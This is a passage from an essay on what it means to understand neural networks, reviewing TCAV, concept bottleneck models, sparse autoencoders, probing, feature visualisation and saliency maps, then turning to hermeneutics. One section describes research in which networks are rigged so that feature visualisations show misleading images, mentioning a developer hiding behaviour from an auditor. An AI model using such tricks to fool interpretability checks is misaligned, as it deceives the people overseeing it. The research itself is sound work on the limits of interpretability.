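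TCAV's weak point is that the direction it uses may not represent the intended concept. If most of the striped examples are also high in contrast, the linear classifier may find a direction for contrast, and the researcher will still label it "stripes". *Explaining Explainability* (2024), by Nicolson and colleagues, found that such vectors can be entangled with related concepts, be inconsistent across layers and depend on where in the image the concept appears. Janizek and colleagues' more recent method, which is related to TCAV, also had trouble with position.

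### Concept bottleneck models

With TCAV, a researcher looks for concepts in a network that already exists. The designers of a concept bottleneck model, such as the one for lesions described earlier, choose the concepts before training. Koh and colleagues described the general scheme in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020):

$$x \;\xrightarrow{\;g\;}\; \hat{c} = (\hat{c}_1, \dots, \hat{c}_k) \;\xrightarrow{\;f\;}\; \hat{y}$$

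The network $g$ turns the photograph into $k$ concept scores, and $f$, which is often a simple formula, computes the output from those scores alone. People have to label the training images for each concept as well as for the final answer. If the designers train both parts together, they minimise

$$L_{\text{output}}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_{\text{concept}}(\hat{c}_j, c_j),$$

where $y$ and $c_j$ are the human labels, each $L$ measures error, and $\lambda$ sets how much errors in the concepts count.

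An invented lesion model with two concepts gives a photograph 0.9 for "irregular border" and 0.2 for "several colours". The second part computes $3 \times 0.9 + 2 \times 0.2 - 2 = 1.1$, which a standard function converts into a 75% probability of malignancy. A doctor who looks at the mole and finds the border regular can set that concept to 0, which lowers the sum to −1.6 and the probability to 17%. Koh and colleagues showed on knee X-rays and bird photographs that such corrections can reduce the model's errors.

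A concept bottleneck model looks like the best case for the argument from concepts. The doctor can state what the output depends on and infer what would happen if a concept changed, which is what Sellars and Brandom ask for. But she understands only the step from concepts to output in this way. The step from the photograph to "irregular border" is still an ordinary neural network. Researchers have since reduced the labelling work by having language models propose the concepts, but this doesn't make the step from photograph to concept easier to understand.

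### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder starts without examples or a list of concepts. Many researchers believe that large networks represent more properties than they have units, with each property spread over many units as a direction in activation space. Williams and colleagues call this the hypothesis that features are "in superposition". If it is right, researchers have to find the directions before labelling anything.

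The autoencoder is a small additional network that takes in a list of activations $a$ from the network under study and tries to reproduce it:

$$z = \max(0,\; W_1 a + b_1), \qquad \hat{a} = W_2 z + b_2$$

The vector $z$ is usually much longer than $a$, and researchers call its entries latents. Each column of $W_2$ is a direction in the original activation space, and its latent determines how much of that direction goes into the reconstruction $\hat{a}$. Training minimises

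$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The left-hand term punishes bad reconstructions, and the right-hand term punishes large latents, so most of them stay at zero for any given input. (Researchers fix the length of each direction, or the program could shrink the latents and lengthen the directions to compensate.)

As a two-dimensional example, suppose $a = (3, 4)$ and the available directions are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. One can rebuild $a$ perfectly as 3 times $(1, 0)$ plus 4 times $(0, 1)$, with a penalty of 7, or as 5 times $(0.6, 0.8)$, with a penalty of 5, so the penalty favours the single direction.

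Human concepts enter the procedure only at the end, when a person or a language model reads the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and writes a label for it. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the procedure to a one-layer language model in 2023. Templeton and colleagues scaled it up in 2024 to as many as 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Many later versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit on how many latents can be active at once, but labelling is still the last step.

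### Do the concepts fit?

Experiments have confirmed that a probe can detect information the network doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence implies another, on data where a property such as verb tense could not help with the answer. Probes could still predict the property from the models' activations with better-than-chance accuracy.

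In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar and colleagues erased information from BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the direction it had found, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing. Before the erasure, a probe could tell whether a word began a phrase about 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. After the erasure, BERT still predicted words just as well, with about 94% accuracy. Erasing information about broad word classes, such as noun and verb, reduced accuracy to about 62%, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at about 90%. Probe accuracy alone would have suggested that both properties mattered to BERT's predictions.

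Williams and colleagues report an argument by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding that the erasure method behind these figures can't distinguish the property it is meant to remove from others correlated with it. So BERT may have depended on something correlated with word class rather than on word class itself. The phrase result is less vulnerable to this objection, because removing too much would have done more damage.

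Labels can also fit only the inputs that people happened to look at. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) compared the sentences that activated the same unit or direction most strongly in different collections of text. Each collection could suggest a clear pattern, but the patterns often didn't match. A researcher who used only one collection would have confidently chosen a label that was much too narrow.

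Automatic labelling makes this problem easier to measure. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and scored the labels by how well they predicted the neurons' activations. Just over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues then tested some of the best-scoring labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They took each label literally and checked whether the neuron responded to everything the label covered and nothing else. Even these labels had high error rates, and when the researchers intervened on the neurons, they found little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role the labels suggested.

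The concept scores of a bottleneck model have human names from the start, but they can also carry other information. Researchers call this leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated it in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) with a model that had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts are false for a 7 and for an 8, so they shouldn't help the model tell which is odd. Yet a model could use the scores to do better than chance on digits other than 4 and 5. For example, a 7 might get 0.03 for "is a 4" while an 8 gets 0.01 (these values are invented), and the second part of the model can learn to use the difference.

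Leakage undermines the inferences that made bottleneck models attractive. When the doctor changes "irregular border" from 0.9 to 0, she may also remove other information that the score carried. One remedy is to round every concept to yes or no, but this usually lowers accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), by Almudévar and colleagues, attributes the problem to the training objective, which encourages scores that predict their concepts but doesn't prevent them from encoding other information.

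Sparse autoencoders have done worst in recent checks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies with randomized weights. A language model then labelled the latents and tested the labels on new text. The labels scored about as well for the random networks, which had learned nothing, as for the trained ones.

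Text has structure before any network processes it, and a random network passes much of that structure on. A latent that responds to one particular word is easy to label in either network, though Heap and colleagues found that latents from the trained networks tended to be more abstract. The result shows that a good labelling score is poor evidence that a label describes anything the network learned to compute, but it doesn't show that the labels for trained networks are false.

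Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. Versions with partly random directions or activation patterns scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on standard tests, for example 0.87 compared with 0.90 for interpretability. Their test on artificial data is more worrying because the true features were known. The autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variance in these data but recovered only 9% of the features.

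Other studies tested whether the latents are useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared classifiers built on latents with ordinary probes on 113 datasets, including ones with few examples or wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage from using latents. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that latents did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests, and gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in its research.

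Autoencoders may not find a unique set of concepts. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and just 30% of the latents were shared between runs. A larger autoencoder may also split one latent into several narrower ones. Williams and colleagues think researchers worry about this because they assume that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one, and Williams and colleagues suggest that different decompositions of a network may likewise suit different purposes.

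This is a good reply to the complaint about splitting, since "dog" and "terrier" can both be correct. It is a weaker reply to the finding that 70% of latents did not recur between runs. Different maps of a city can all be useful, but each has to be accurate, and the random baselines raise doubts about the accuracy of the latents. Some networks may also not divide into separately meaningful parts. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) distinguishes models that are "locally semantically decomposable" from models that are decomposable only holistically. A list of labelled parts would be the wrong way to describe a holistic model, however good the labels.

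### The reply from interventions

Defenders of concept-based methods can accept most of these results but blame poor evidence rather than the use of concepts, and argue that interventions supply better evidence. Williams and colleagues describe one such case. Several teams had used probes to read from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and some called this the model's belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that the probes generalised badly and that nobody had shown that the model used the information. Marks and Tegmark (2024) then built new datasets and intervened on directions in the activations to test whether they affected the model's outputs as expected.

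When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This surely shows that the label is related to what the latent does. Interventions provide what was missing in the case of the wand, because the researcher learns what follows from an activation as well as what precedes it.

Intervening on a network's activations doesn't always settle which concept a direction represents. Suppose a researcher pushes the activations along the "stripes" direction and the zebra score rises. The score would also rise if the direction stood for high contrast, or for stripes and contrast together. To decide between these labels, she would need cases that separate them, such as a striped object in pale grey or a black-and-white chessboard. A very strong intervention may also put the network in a state that no real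 input produces, and how it responds there may be a poor guide to how it normally works.

Whether the labels are useful for control is a separate question. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu and colleagues compared ways of making a language model bring a given concept into its answers. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any of the methods that changed activations, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. This is weak evidence against the labels, since someone can understand a machine without having the best way to steer it. But it weakens the case of defenders who offer successful steering as the main evidence for the labels.

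Interventions therefore support part of the argument that understanding means putting things into concepts. A concept describes something in the network if the researcher can say when the activation occurs, what follows from it, and where the description fails. Few labels have met all three conditions, and a method that only outputs a word doesn't show that any of them is met.

### New words

So far the trouble has been that people attach the wrong concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that often no existing concept is the right one. Kim also led the work on TCAV, which makes her a notable critic of relying on familiar concepts. Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that humans and machines divide up the world differently. Their example is the 37th move in the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016, which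 surprised the best human players. AlphaGo may have recognised a pattern on the board for which Go players had no concept. (Researchers have since tried to teach new chess concepts from a similar program to grandmasters.)

Hewitt and colleagues think familiar words encourage confirmation bias. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit whose activation matched the sentiment of texts fairly well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues don't think the label is bad, but they would rather write something like "sentiment$_M$", with an M for machine, as a reminder that what the unit tracks may differ from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

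Scientists who use networks to make discoveries have a related problem. *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022) points out that translating a model's output into scientific concepts can require theoretical assumptions about the domain the model is supposed to help scientists understand. If that theory is missing or wrong, the translation will be too. Boge calls the gap between networks' scientific success and human understanding the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The name suggests a horse that really can do arithmetic, though nobody can tell how.

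Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that existing words are enough because they can always be combined into longer descriptions. They admit that this may be possible for any concept, but argue that long descriptions make communication and further combination impractical, as anyone who had to do without the word "house" would find. This is a sensible case for new words, but it supports a weaker claim than the one in their title. If a paragraph of ordinary English can express what a new word expresses, people can understand AI with their existing vocabulary, only more slowly.

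They have a stronger argument against the idea that the two sets of concepts will converge as models improve. Human and machine concepts may have come closer while machines were catching up with people, but machines that surpass people will probably use concepts people lack. They also reject the hope that a complete map of a network's parts would be enough to understand it, since biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still do not understand how it works.

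To show what a new word might be, they added one to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model from Google. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. They trained only the new word's embedding, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers to prompts that contained the word. One new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a given length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met the length requirement on their test prompts with "ensure", but met it much more often with the new word.

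Another word was meant to make answers more varied. They tested it by having Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Someone who guesses at random finds the right number within $n$ tries with probability

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^n,$$

which is 69% after 10 tries. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 tries its chance was only about 20%. The new word raised it substantially.

In these two experiments, people communicated human concepts to a machine, but the experiment in the other direction matters more for understanding. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own answers and trained a new word, "good$_M$", on the difference between the answers it scored highest and lowest. They then asked for answers that were "extremely good$_M$" or "extremely not good$_M$". Gemma scored 50 answers of each kind, giving the "extremely good$_M$" ones an average of 3.8 out of 5 and the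 "extremely not good$_M$" ones 3.2. The word had an effect when combined with "not", even though training had never paired them, so it shows a little of the recombination that Evans asked for.

The difference in scores is modest, and Gemma gave most answers a 4 anyway, but people learned something more interesting from the word. A request for an "extremely good$_M$" tiramisu recipe produced one in effusive, rich language, while a request for an "extremely not good$_M$" one produced a refusal, a kind of answer that Gemma often gave its lowest scores. Hewitt and colleagues could report all of this in ordinary English. Before they looked at such answers, they, like the owner of the wand, could use the word reliably but had no idea what followed from it.

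## Understanding as imagining a model

Hewitt and colleagues learned from reading examples what "good$_M$" meant. Some philosophers think this step is essential, because a person can make little use of a concept until she can imagine an instance of it.

Immanuel Kant gave this thought its best-known form in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He distinguished concepts, which are general, from intuitions, which present particular things in space and time, and he held that knowledge needs both. He wrote that thoughts without content are empty and intuitions without concepts are blind. The imagination joins the two by using what Kant calls a schema, a rule for producing pictures. Being able to produce pictures matters more here than having one, because any single picture of a triangle shows particular angles and so doesn't fit triangles in general. Similarly, someone with the schema for "dog"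 can sketch a four-legged animal in her mind without copying any dog she has met.

### Mechanical models and the atom

In a lecture in Baltimore in 1884, the physicist Lord Kelvin said, "If I can make a mechanical model, I can understand it" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Make a mechanical model*). In the same lecture series, he modelled a molecule as a set of nested shells joined by springs, and used this model to work out how light passes through matter. Such a model is appealing because one can imagine pushing on a shell and follow what happens to the others. As de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner recount in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* (2009), Kelvin's approach had wide support in the mid-nineteenth century, but quantum theory showed that it couldn't work everywhere.

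Werner Heisenberg's quantum theory of 1925 used arrays of numbers, called matrices, to relate quantities that physicists could measure, such as the frequency and brightness of the light that atoms emit. It offered no model of the atom and no account of where the electrons were. Erwin Schrödinger wrote in 1926 that the theory's algebra had left him "discouraged not to say repelled", according to MacTutor's *Wave versus matrix mechanics*. He developed a rival theory that described electrons as waves. He argued that people can't change their habit of thinking in space and time, and that "what we cannot comprehend within it we cannot understand at all."

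The quarrel was partly about the meaning of the German word *anschaulich*, which can be either "visualisable" or "intelligible". Heisenberg replied in 1927 that a theory is *anschaulich* if physicists can see what it implies for experiments in simple cases, even if they cannot picture anything. *Spacetime visualisation and the intelligibility of physical theories* explains that De Regt later based his own criterion of intelligibility on this reinterpretation. His criterion is the ability to recognise a theory's consequences without exact calculation.

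Events partly supported both men. Physicists found Schrödinger's theory much easier to use. They could derive the colours of light that hydrogen emits fairly directly, whereas the same derivation with matrices was extremely complicated. But his waves don't exist in ordinary space. The wave for $n$ electrons needs $3n$ dimensions, so even two electrons need six, which nobody can picture. *Visualization as a tool for understanding* (De Regt, 2014) concludes that visualisation is an effective tool for understanding but isn't necessary for it. Physicists use Feynman diagrams, for example, which are small drawings of lines that meet at points, to organise calculations about particles, though the drawings don't depict the particles' actual paths.

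*Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* raises one objection, that physicists already understand quantum mechanics by de Regt's criterion, even though Richard Feynman said that nobody does. It seems possible to accept both claims.

A physicist who can predict roughly how a laser will behave understands lasers, even if she can't say what the theory implies about what the world is like. Feynman's remark fits this kind of failure to understand.

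If Schrödinger was right, the prospects for understanding neural networks are poor, because no one can visualise a 1,000-dimensional space of activations. On de Regt's view, researchers may use whatever pictures help them, but they have to show that the pictures do help.

### Looking at a picture and running a model

Psychologists have a more precise idea of what happens when someone imagines a mechanism. Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that people carry small-scale models of reality in their heads and use them to try out actions before taking them. Philip Johnson-Laird developed this into a theory of reasoning in *Mental Models* (1983). Suppose someone hears that the knife is to the right of the plate and the spoon is to the left of the plate. According to his theory, she builds a model in which the three objects stand in a row and reads off that the spoon is to the left of the knife, rather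 than applying rules of logic to the sentences.

The theory predicts that people will make more mistakes when a description fits more than one arrangement. If she hears instead that the knife and the spoon are both to the right of the plate, two arrangements fit, and she has to build both to notice that she can't tell whether the knife or the spoon is further left. Ruth Byrne and Johnson-Laird found that people do worse on problems that call for more than one model.

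A mental model in this sense must have parts that stand in the same relations as the parts of the thing, so that changing one part changes the others in the right way. It needn't look like anything. A photograph of a clock's gears looks more like the clock than a diagram does, but someone who understands the diagram can work out which way the last gear turns if the first one turns left. *Machine understanding*, a review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues of what it could mean for machines to understand, presents this ability as the philosopher James Woodward's test: someone who grasps a system can answer questions about what would happen if things were different.

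A mental picture can give someone the impression of understanding a concept they can't use. In an interview (Brain Inspired, *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, 2025), de Regt discusses readers who have met a technical term so often that they can visualise it. He says they still don't understand the concept if they can't do anything with it.

### Is imagery necessary?

Chen and colleagues give an example that seems to favour imagery. A person may know that the sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the earth, but seem to understand this much better after seeing a bowling ball beside a peppercorn. They leave open whether she now understands the same thing more deeply or has gained another kind of understanding, which beings without consciousness might never have.

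It helps to ask what she can now work out. The figure of 1,300,000 refers to volume. The sun's width is the cube root of that number times the earth's:

$$\sqrt[3]{1{,}300{,}000} \approx 109$$

If the sun is a bowling ball 21.6 cm across, the earth is a small peppercorn about 2 mm across. Most people can't take cube roots in their heads, so the original number gave them little idea of how the two bodies would look side by side. The ball and peppercorn make this clear immediately. But they don't show that the peppercorn should be about 23 metres away, and a reader who knows only the picture may put it much too close. Much of the improvement therefore comes from having the fact in a form that makes certain questions easy to answer. The experience of seeing the difference may also add something, but the example doesn't show that it adds understanding rather than vividness.

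Some people can't form mental images, a condition that the neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues named aphantasia in 2015. They had earlier described a man, MX, who suddenly lost his imagery after a heart procedure but still performed normally on standard tests of visual imagery and visual memory. Ed Catmull, a founder of the film studio Pixar, has the condition too, yet he understands shapes well enough to have helped develop the mathematics that computers use to draw curved surfaces.

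A defender of imagery could reply that such people have images they aren't aware of. That may be true, but it would mean that understanding doesn't depend on conscious pictures. Some evidence suggests that pictures can even hinder reasoning. Markus Knauff and Johnson-Laird reported in 2002 that people reasoned more slowly with relations that are easy to picture but hard to lay out in space, such as "dirtier than", than with other relations. Imaginative modelling is therefore a more plausible account of understanding if it requires a model that a person can run, and treats imagery as one way of running it.

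We can fairly judge the pictures that researchers make of a network by whether people who have studied them are better at predicting what the network will do.

### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation is a method for finding out what a unit responds to by making an image that activates it as strongly as possible. The program looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big],$$

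where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation for the image $x$, $R(x)$ is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. It starts from random noise and calculates, for every pixel, whether making it slightly lighter or darker would raise the quantity in brackets. It changes all the pixels a little in the right direction and repeats this many times. The calculation resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

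The unit described in the first section, which detects an edge between two pixels, is small enough to work through by hand. Its activation is $2x_1 - 3x_2 - 0.5$, or zero if that is negative, and darkness runs from 0 (white) to 1 (black). Without a penalty, the best image is a black pixel beside a white one, which gives an activation of 1.5. If the researcher penalises sharp contrasts by subtracting $1.25(x_1 - x_2)^2$, the best image becomes $(0.8, 0)$, a dark grey pixel beside a white one, with an activation of 1.1. The penalty makes the pixel grey, since the unit itself responds more strongly to black.

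In real networks, the penalty has a much larger effect. Without one, the result usually looks like noise, so researchers add penalties until they get pictures of things like fur, eyes or feathers. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) wanted to know whether people can learn anything about the network from these pictures.

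The experiments used Inception V1, a network trained on ImageNet, and tested people's understanding of its feature maps, which are groups of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. Participants saw reference images for one feature map, including some that activated it very strongly. They then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. The reference images were synthetic ones made by feature visualisation in some trials and photographs from ImageNet in others. Ten people took part in the main comparison, and 23 in a second experiment.

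| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82% |
| Photographs | 92% |
| Guessing | 50% |

Participants who saw no reference images did little better than guessing, so the synthetic images clearly helped. But the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues meant only as a simple baseline, helped more. People also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs and felt more confident. With one reference image instead of nine, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople, and choosing feature maps that looked easy to interpret made no significant difference.

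The test was easy because the researchers wanted to see how well people could do at best, so they picked one new photograph with very high activation and one with very low. The reference photographs may also have had an unfair advantage, since participants could pick whichever new photograph looked more like them. Someone can match pictures this way without knowing what the network computes.

Zimmermann and others set a harder task in 2021. Participants saw a photograph with a patch covering one of two places and had to say which placement reduced a unit's activation more. This "what if" question comes closer to testing whether people have a model they can run. Participants were right 67% of the time with synthetic reference images, about as often with photographs as references, and 60% of the time with no reference images. A gain of seven percentage points is rather small for a method that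 shapes many researchers' ideas about what goes on inside networks.

### Pictures that mislead

People might do badly with feature visualisations because the pictures are hard to read or because they show the wrong thing. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) investigated the second possibility in *Don't trust your eyes* by building networks in which feature visualisation fails completely.

Feature visualisation starts from noise and ends with a synthetic image, and the image never looks like a normal photograph along the way. The researchers trained a small detector to tell photographs from these synthetic images, which it did with 99.49% accuracy, and built it into Inception V1. A unit for feathers still responded to feathers in photographs but responded to doughnuts when the input was synthetic, so anyone who visualised it would see a doughnut and draw the wrong conclusion. The researchers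 could do this to every unit in the last layer, and could even make the visualisations show the *Mona Lisa*, while the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they made all 512 units in a layer of a different network produce nearly identical pictures, with no loss of accuracy.

Most developers have no reason to sabotage their own networks. Geirhos and colleagues mention a company that wants to hide something from an auditor, but they accept that such cases may be rare. They mainly wanted to show that a network can process synthetic images and photographs differently, and they then looked for signs of this in ordinary networks. If a synthetic "cat" image explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. They found that synthetic images mostly took different paths through the network.

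They also proved that feature visualisation can be reliable only for a very small set of functions, and that someone has to know a lot about a network already to be sure that it belongs to this set. The two-pixel example shows roughly why. Compare the edge detector with a second unit that has weights 1 and −1 and a bias of 0.5:

| Image | Edge detector | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Black beside white | 1.5 | 1.5 |
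| Both black | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both white | 0 | 0.5 |

Without a penalty, both units produce the same picture and reach the same peak activation. But the second unit is also active for two black pixels and for two white ones, where there is no edge. The picture shows where a function is highest, but the function's values elsewhere could be almost anything.

Feature visualisation is still useful, as Geirhos and colleagues say explicitly. The finding about ordinary networks is also open to some doubt, because an image can activate a unit for the right reason and still activate many other units in unusual ways. But the results mean that a clear picture is weak evidence about how a network processes photographs.

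### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map that marks the pixels that mattered most for one output. In the simplest version, the program runs a photograph $x$ through the network and gets a score $S$, such as the score for "bird". It then works backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x},$$

which is a list of how fast the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Finally, it colours each pixel according to the size of its number. This is the slope of the line $6x - 9$ from the earlier example, with one slope for each pixel, so it too answers "what if" questions about very small changes only.

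Plain gradient maps look speckled, and researchers have devised many variants that look better. One multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. Another, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. Guided Backprop discards negative values while passing gradients back through the network, and GradCAM uses the gradients at a late layer to make a coarser map.

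In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 network with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting at the output and continuing until all 17 blocks were random. After each step, they compared the new map with the original. A map that explains the trained network should change a lot, because the randomised network can no longer classify images.

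Plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps changed when the researchers randomised the model's weights. Guided Backprop maps, and maps that combine it with GradCAM, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. For integrated gradients and for gradients multiplied by pixel values, the results depended on how the researchers compared the maps. When they kept the signs of the numbers, the similarity vanished almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. When they ignored the signs, as many displays do, the maps stayed similar, and a person could still make out the bird.

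A three-pixel image shows how this can happen. Let the model multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results, so that the gradients are simply the weights:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient, trained model | 4 | −2 | 3 |
| Gradient, random model | −1 | 5 | 2 |
| Gradient × image, trained model | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Gradient × image, random model | 0 | 5 | 0 |

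The two gradient maps are clearly different. After multiplication by the image, both maps are zero wherever the image is zero. If the program ignores signs and makes the largest value white, each map is a single white pixel in the middle, just like the image. Someone who looks at either map will think that the model has found the object.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised the shuffled labels with over 95% accuracy but could only guess on new images. Some maps for these networks still highlighted the shape of a handwritten digit, and an analyst could have taken them for real explanations. The researchers pointed out that a program that only finds edges, without using a network, produces pictures very much like some saliency maps. People expect a bird detector to use the bird's outline, so they readily accept a map that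 shows the outline as an explanation.

Binder and others argued in 2023 that the test is unsuitable for ranking methods. When researchers randomise a network from the top down, they argued, the lower layers still process the image as before, so some similarity between the maps is to be expected and shouldn't count against a method. This is a reasonable objection to judging methods by small differences, but it is a weaker defence of Guided Backprop, whose maps stayed almost the same after researchers had randomised the whole network.

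Passing the test also doesn't prove that a saliency map is meaningful. A program that used the weights to generate meaningless speckle would pass, because different weights would give different speckle. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares how much each pixel matters to each possible class and sets the pixel to zero unless it matters most to the class in question. When the researchers applied this to a network trained on random labels, the shape of a handwritten 3 disappeared from the map, as it should. This removes a known fault but doesn't show that the remaining pixels are the right ones.

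Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier whose output is a sum of contributions from separate patches of the image. Its maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights, and they infer that the highlighted regions are the ones the model really uses. The classifier's design supports this better than the test does, because the contributions are part of the calculation that produces the output. The random baselines for sparse autoencoders in 2025 and 2026, described in the previous section, follow the same reasoning as Adebayo and colleagues' test and gave similarly disappointing results.

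### Flat maps of activation space

Researchers also draw maps of a network's activations. They run many inputs through the network and use a program to plot one layer's activations in two dimensions, with one point per input. If pictures of melanomas form one cluster and pictures of harmless moles form another, the network appears to separate the two.

Such a map usually has to distort distances. Suppose a network treats four skin diseases as equally different, so that all the distances between their points are 1. Three of the points fit on a page as the corners of a triangle with equal sides. The fourth would have to be 1 away from each corner, but the only place on the page that is equally far from all three is the centre of the triangle, and its distance from each corner is

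$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.58.$$

A plane can contain at most three points that are all the same distance from one another, while the activation space of a layer with 1,000 units can contain up to 1,001.

The program has to distort some of the distances between the diseases. If it puts the fourth disease at the centre, that disease looks like a mixture of the other three. If it puts the four at the corners of a square, the diagonals are 41% longer than the sides, so two pairs of diseases look less alike than the rest. Both impressions are false, and nothing on the page shows this.

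Different methods lose different information. Principal component analysis shows the points from the angle at which they are most spread out. t-SNE, a popular method, is designed to keep close neighbours together but is less accurate over longer distances. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson showed in 2016 that, with some settings, t-SNE produces apparent clusters from random points. Biologists use such maps to study thousands of genes at once. Chari and Pachter (2023) forced data about cells into the outline of an elephant, and by several measures the elephant preserved the original distances about as well as the standard maps did.

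None of this matters if the points lie close to a plane. In a network that adds numbers, described later, they form circles, which a flat picture shows well. But a researcher has to check that the points are close to a plane in the original space, for instance by measuring distances there or calculating how much of the variation the picture leaves out.

### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Many researchers who use these pictures would accept all the results above and say they never meant a picture to be the final explanation. Borowski and colleagues describe one such approach, which Chris Olah and others promote, as a kind of natural science in which researchers study a network closely, make claims about it, and keep each claim until evidence refutes it. These researchers use pictures to help form claims and interventions to test them.

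The best example is probably a study of curves by Cammarata, Olah and others, published in parts in 2020 and 2021. In Inception V1, the visualisations of some units showed curved lines, each group at a different angle, which suggested that the units detect curves. The researchers then drew artificial curves, turned them gradually, and recorded how the activations rose and fell. They also traced the weights that connect these units to line detectors in earlier layers. Finally, they built their own curve detectors by setting the weights of a small network by hand, and these behaved much like the originals. By then they could say how the units would respond if a curve were tilted or straightened, and they no longer needed the first pictures to support their claim.

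This is a good answer to the charge that pictures are worthless, but it also gives them a smaller role, since the understanding came from the tests. If a picture is only supposed to suggest ideas, it should be compared with sources of ideas that are easier to get. In Borowski and colleagues' experiments, a few photographs from the dataset were better guides than synthetic images.

Pictures also suggest only features that people can see. Borowski and colleagues mention that networks may be sensitive to features that people can't perceive. One reason to take this seriously is that tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to a person, can make a network misclassify it. A researcher who looks for curves and fur will find some, but may overlook a pattern that looks like noise to her and matters more to the output.

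## Understanding as finding personal meaning

A doctor may describe a lesion classifier using the right concepts and predict how its score would change for a darker mole, yet fail to grasp what a high score means to her patient. Philosophers in the hermeneutic tradition would say that she still has something to understand. Hermeneutics began as the art of interpreting scripture and poetry, and grew during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries into a general theory of how people understand texts, actions and one another.

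### Explaining nature and understanding life

The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) wanted to give history and the other human sciences a sound foundation without modelling them on physics. In his best-known statement of the difference between explanation and understanding, from 1894, he wrote that we explain "through purely intellectual processes" but understand "through the cooperation of all the powers of the mind", which include feeling and willing (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey*, 2008). A physicist explains a landslide by finding laws that cover it. A historian who asks why a general surrendered can also draw on her own experience of fear and exhaustion.

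Dilthey allowed explanation some place in the human sciences. He thought there might be causal laws of economic growth, for example, though not of history as a whole. In the 1890s he believed that people understand their own lived experience directly. From 1900 he held that having an experience isn't enough to understand it, and that people come to understand themselves by interpreting what they have said and done in its historical setting. He had given feeling a place in understanding, but he came to think that it needed checking against something outside the person who feels.

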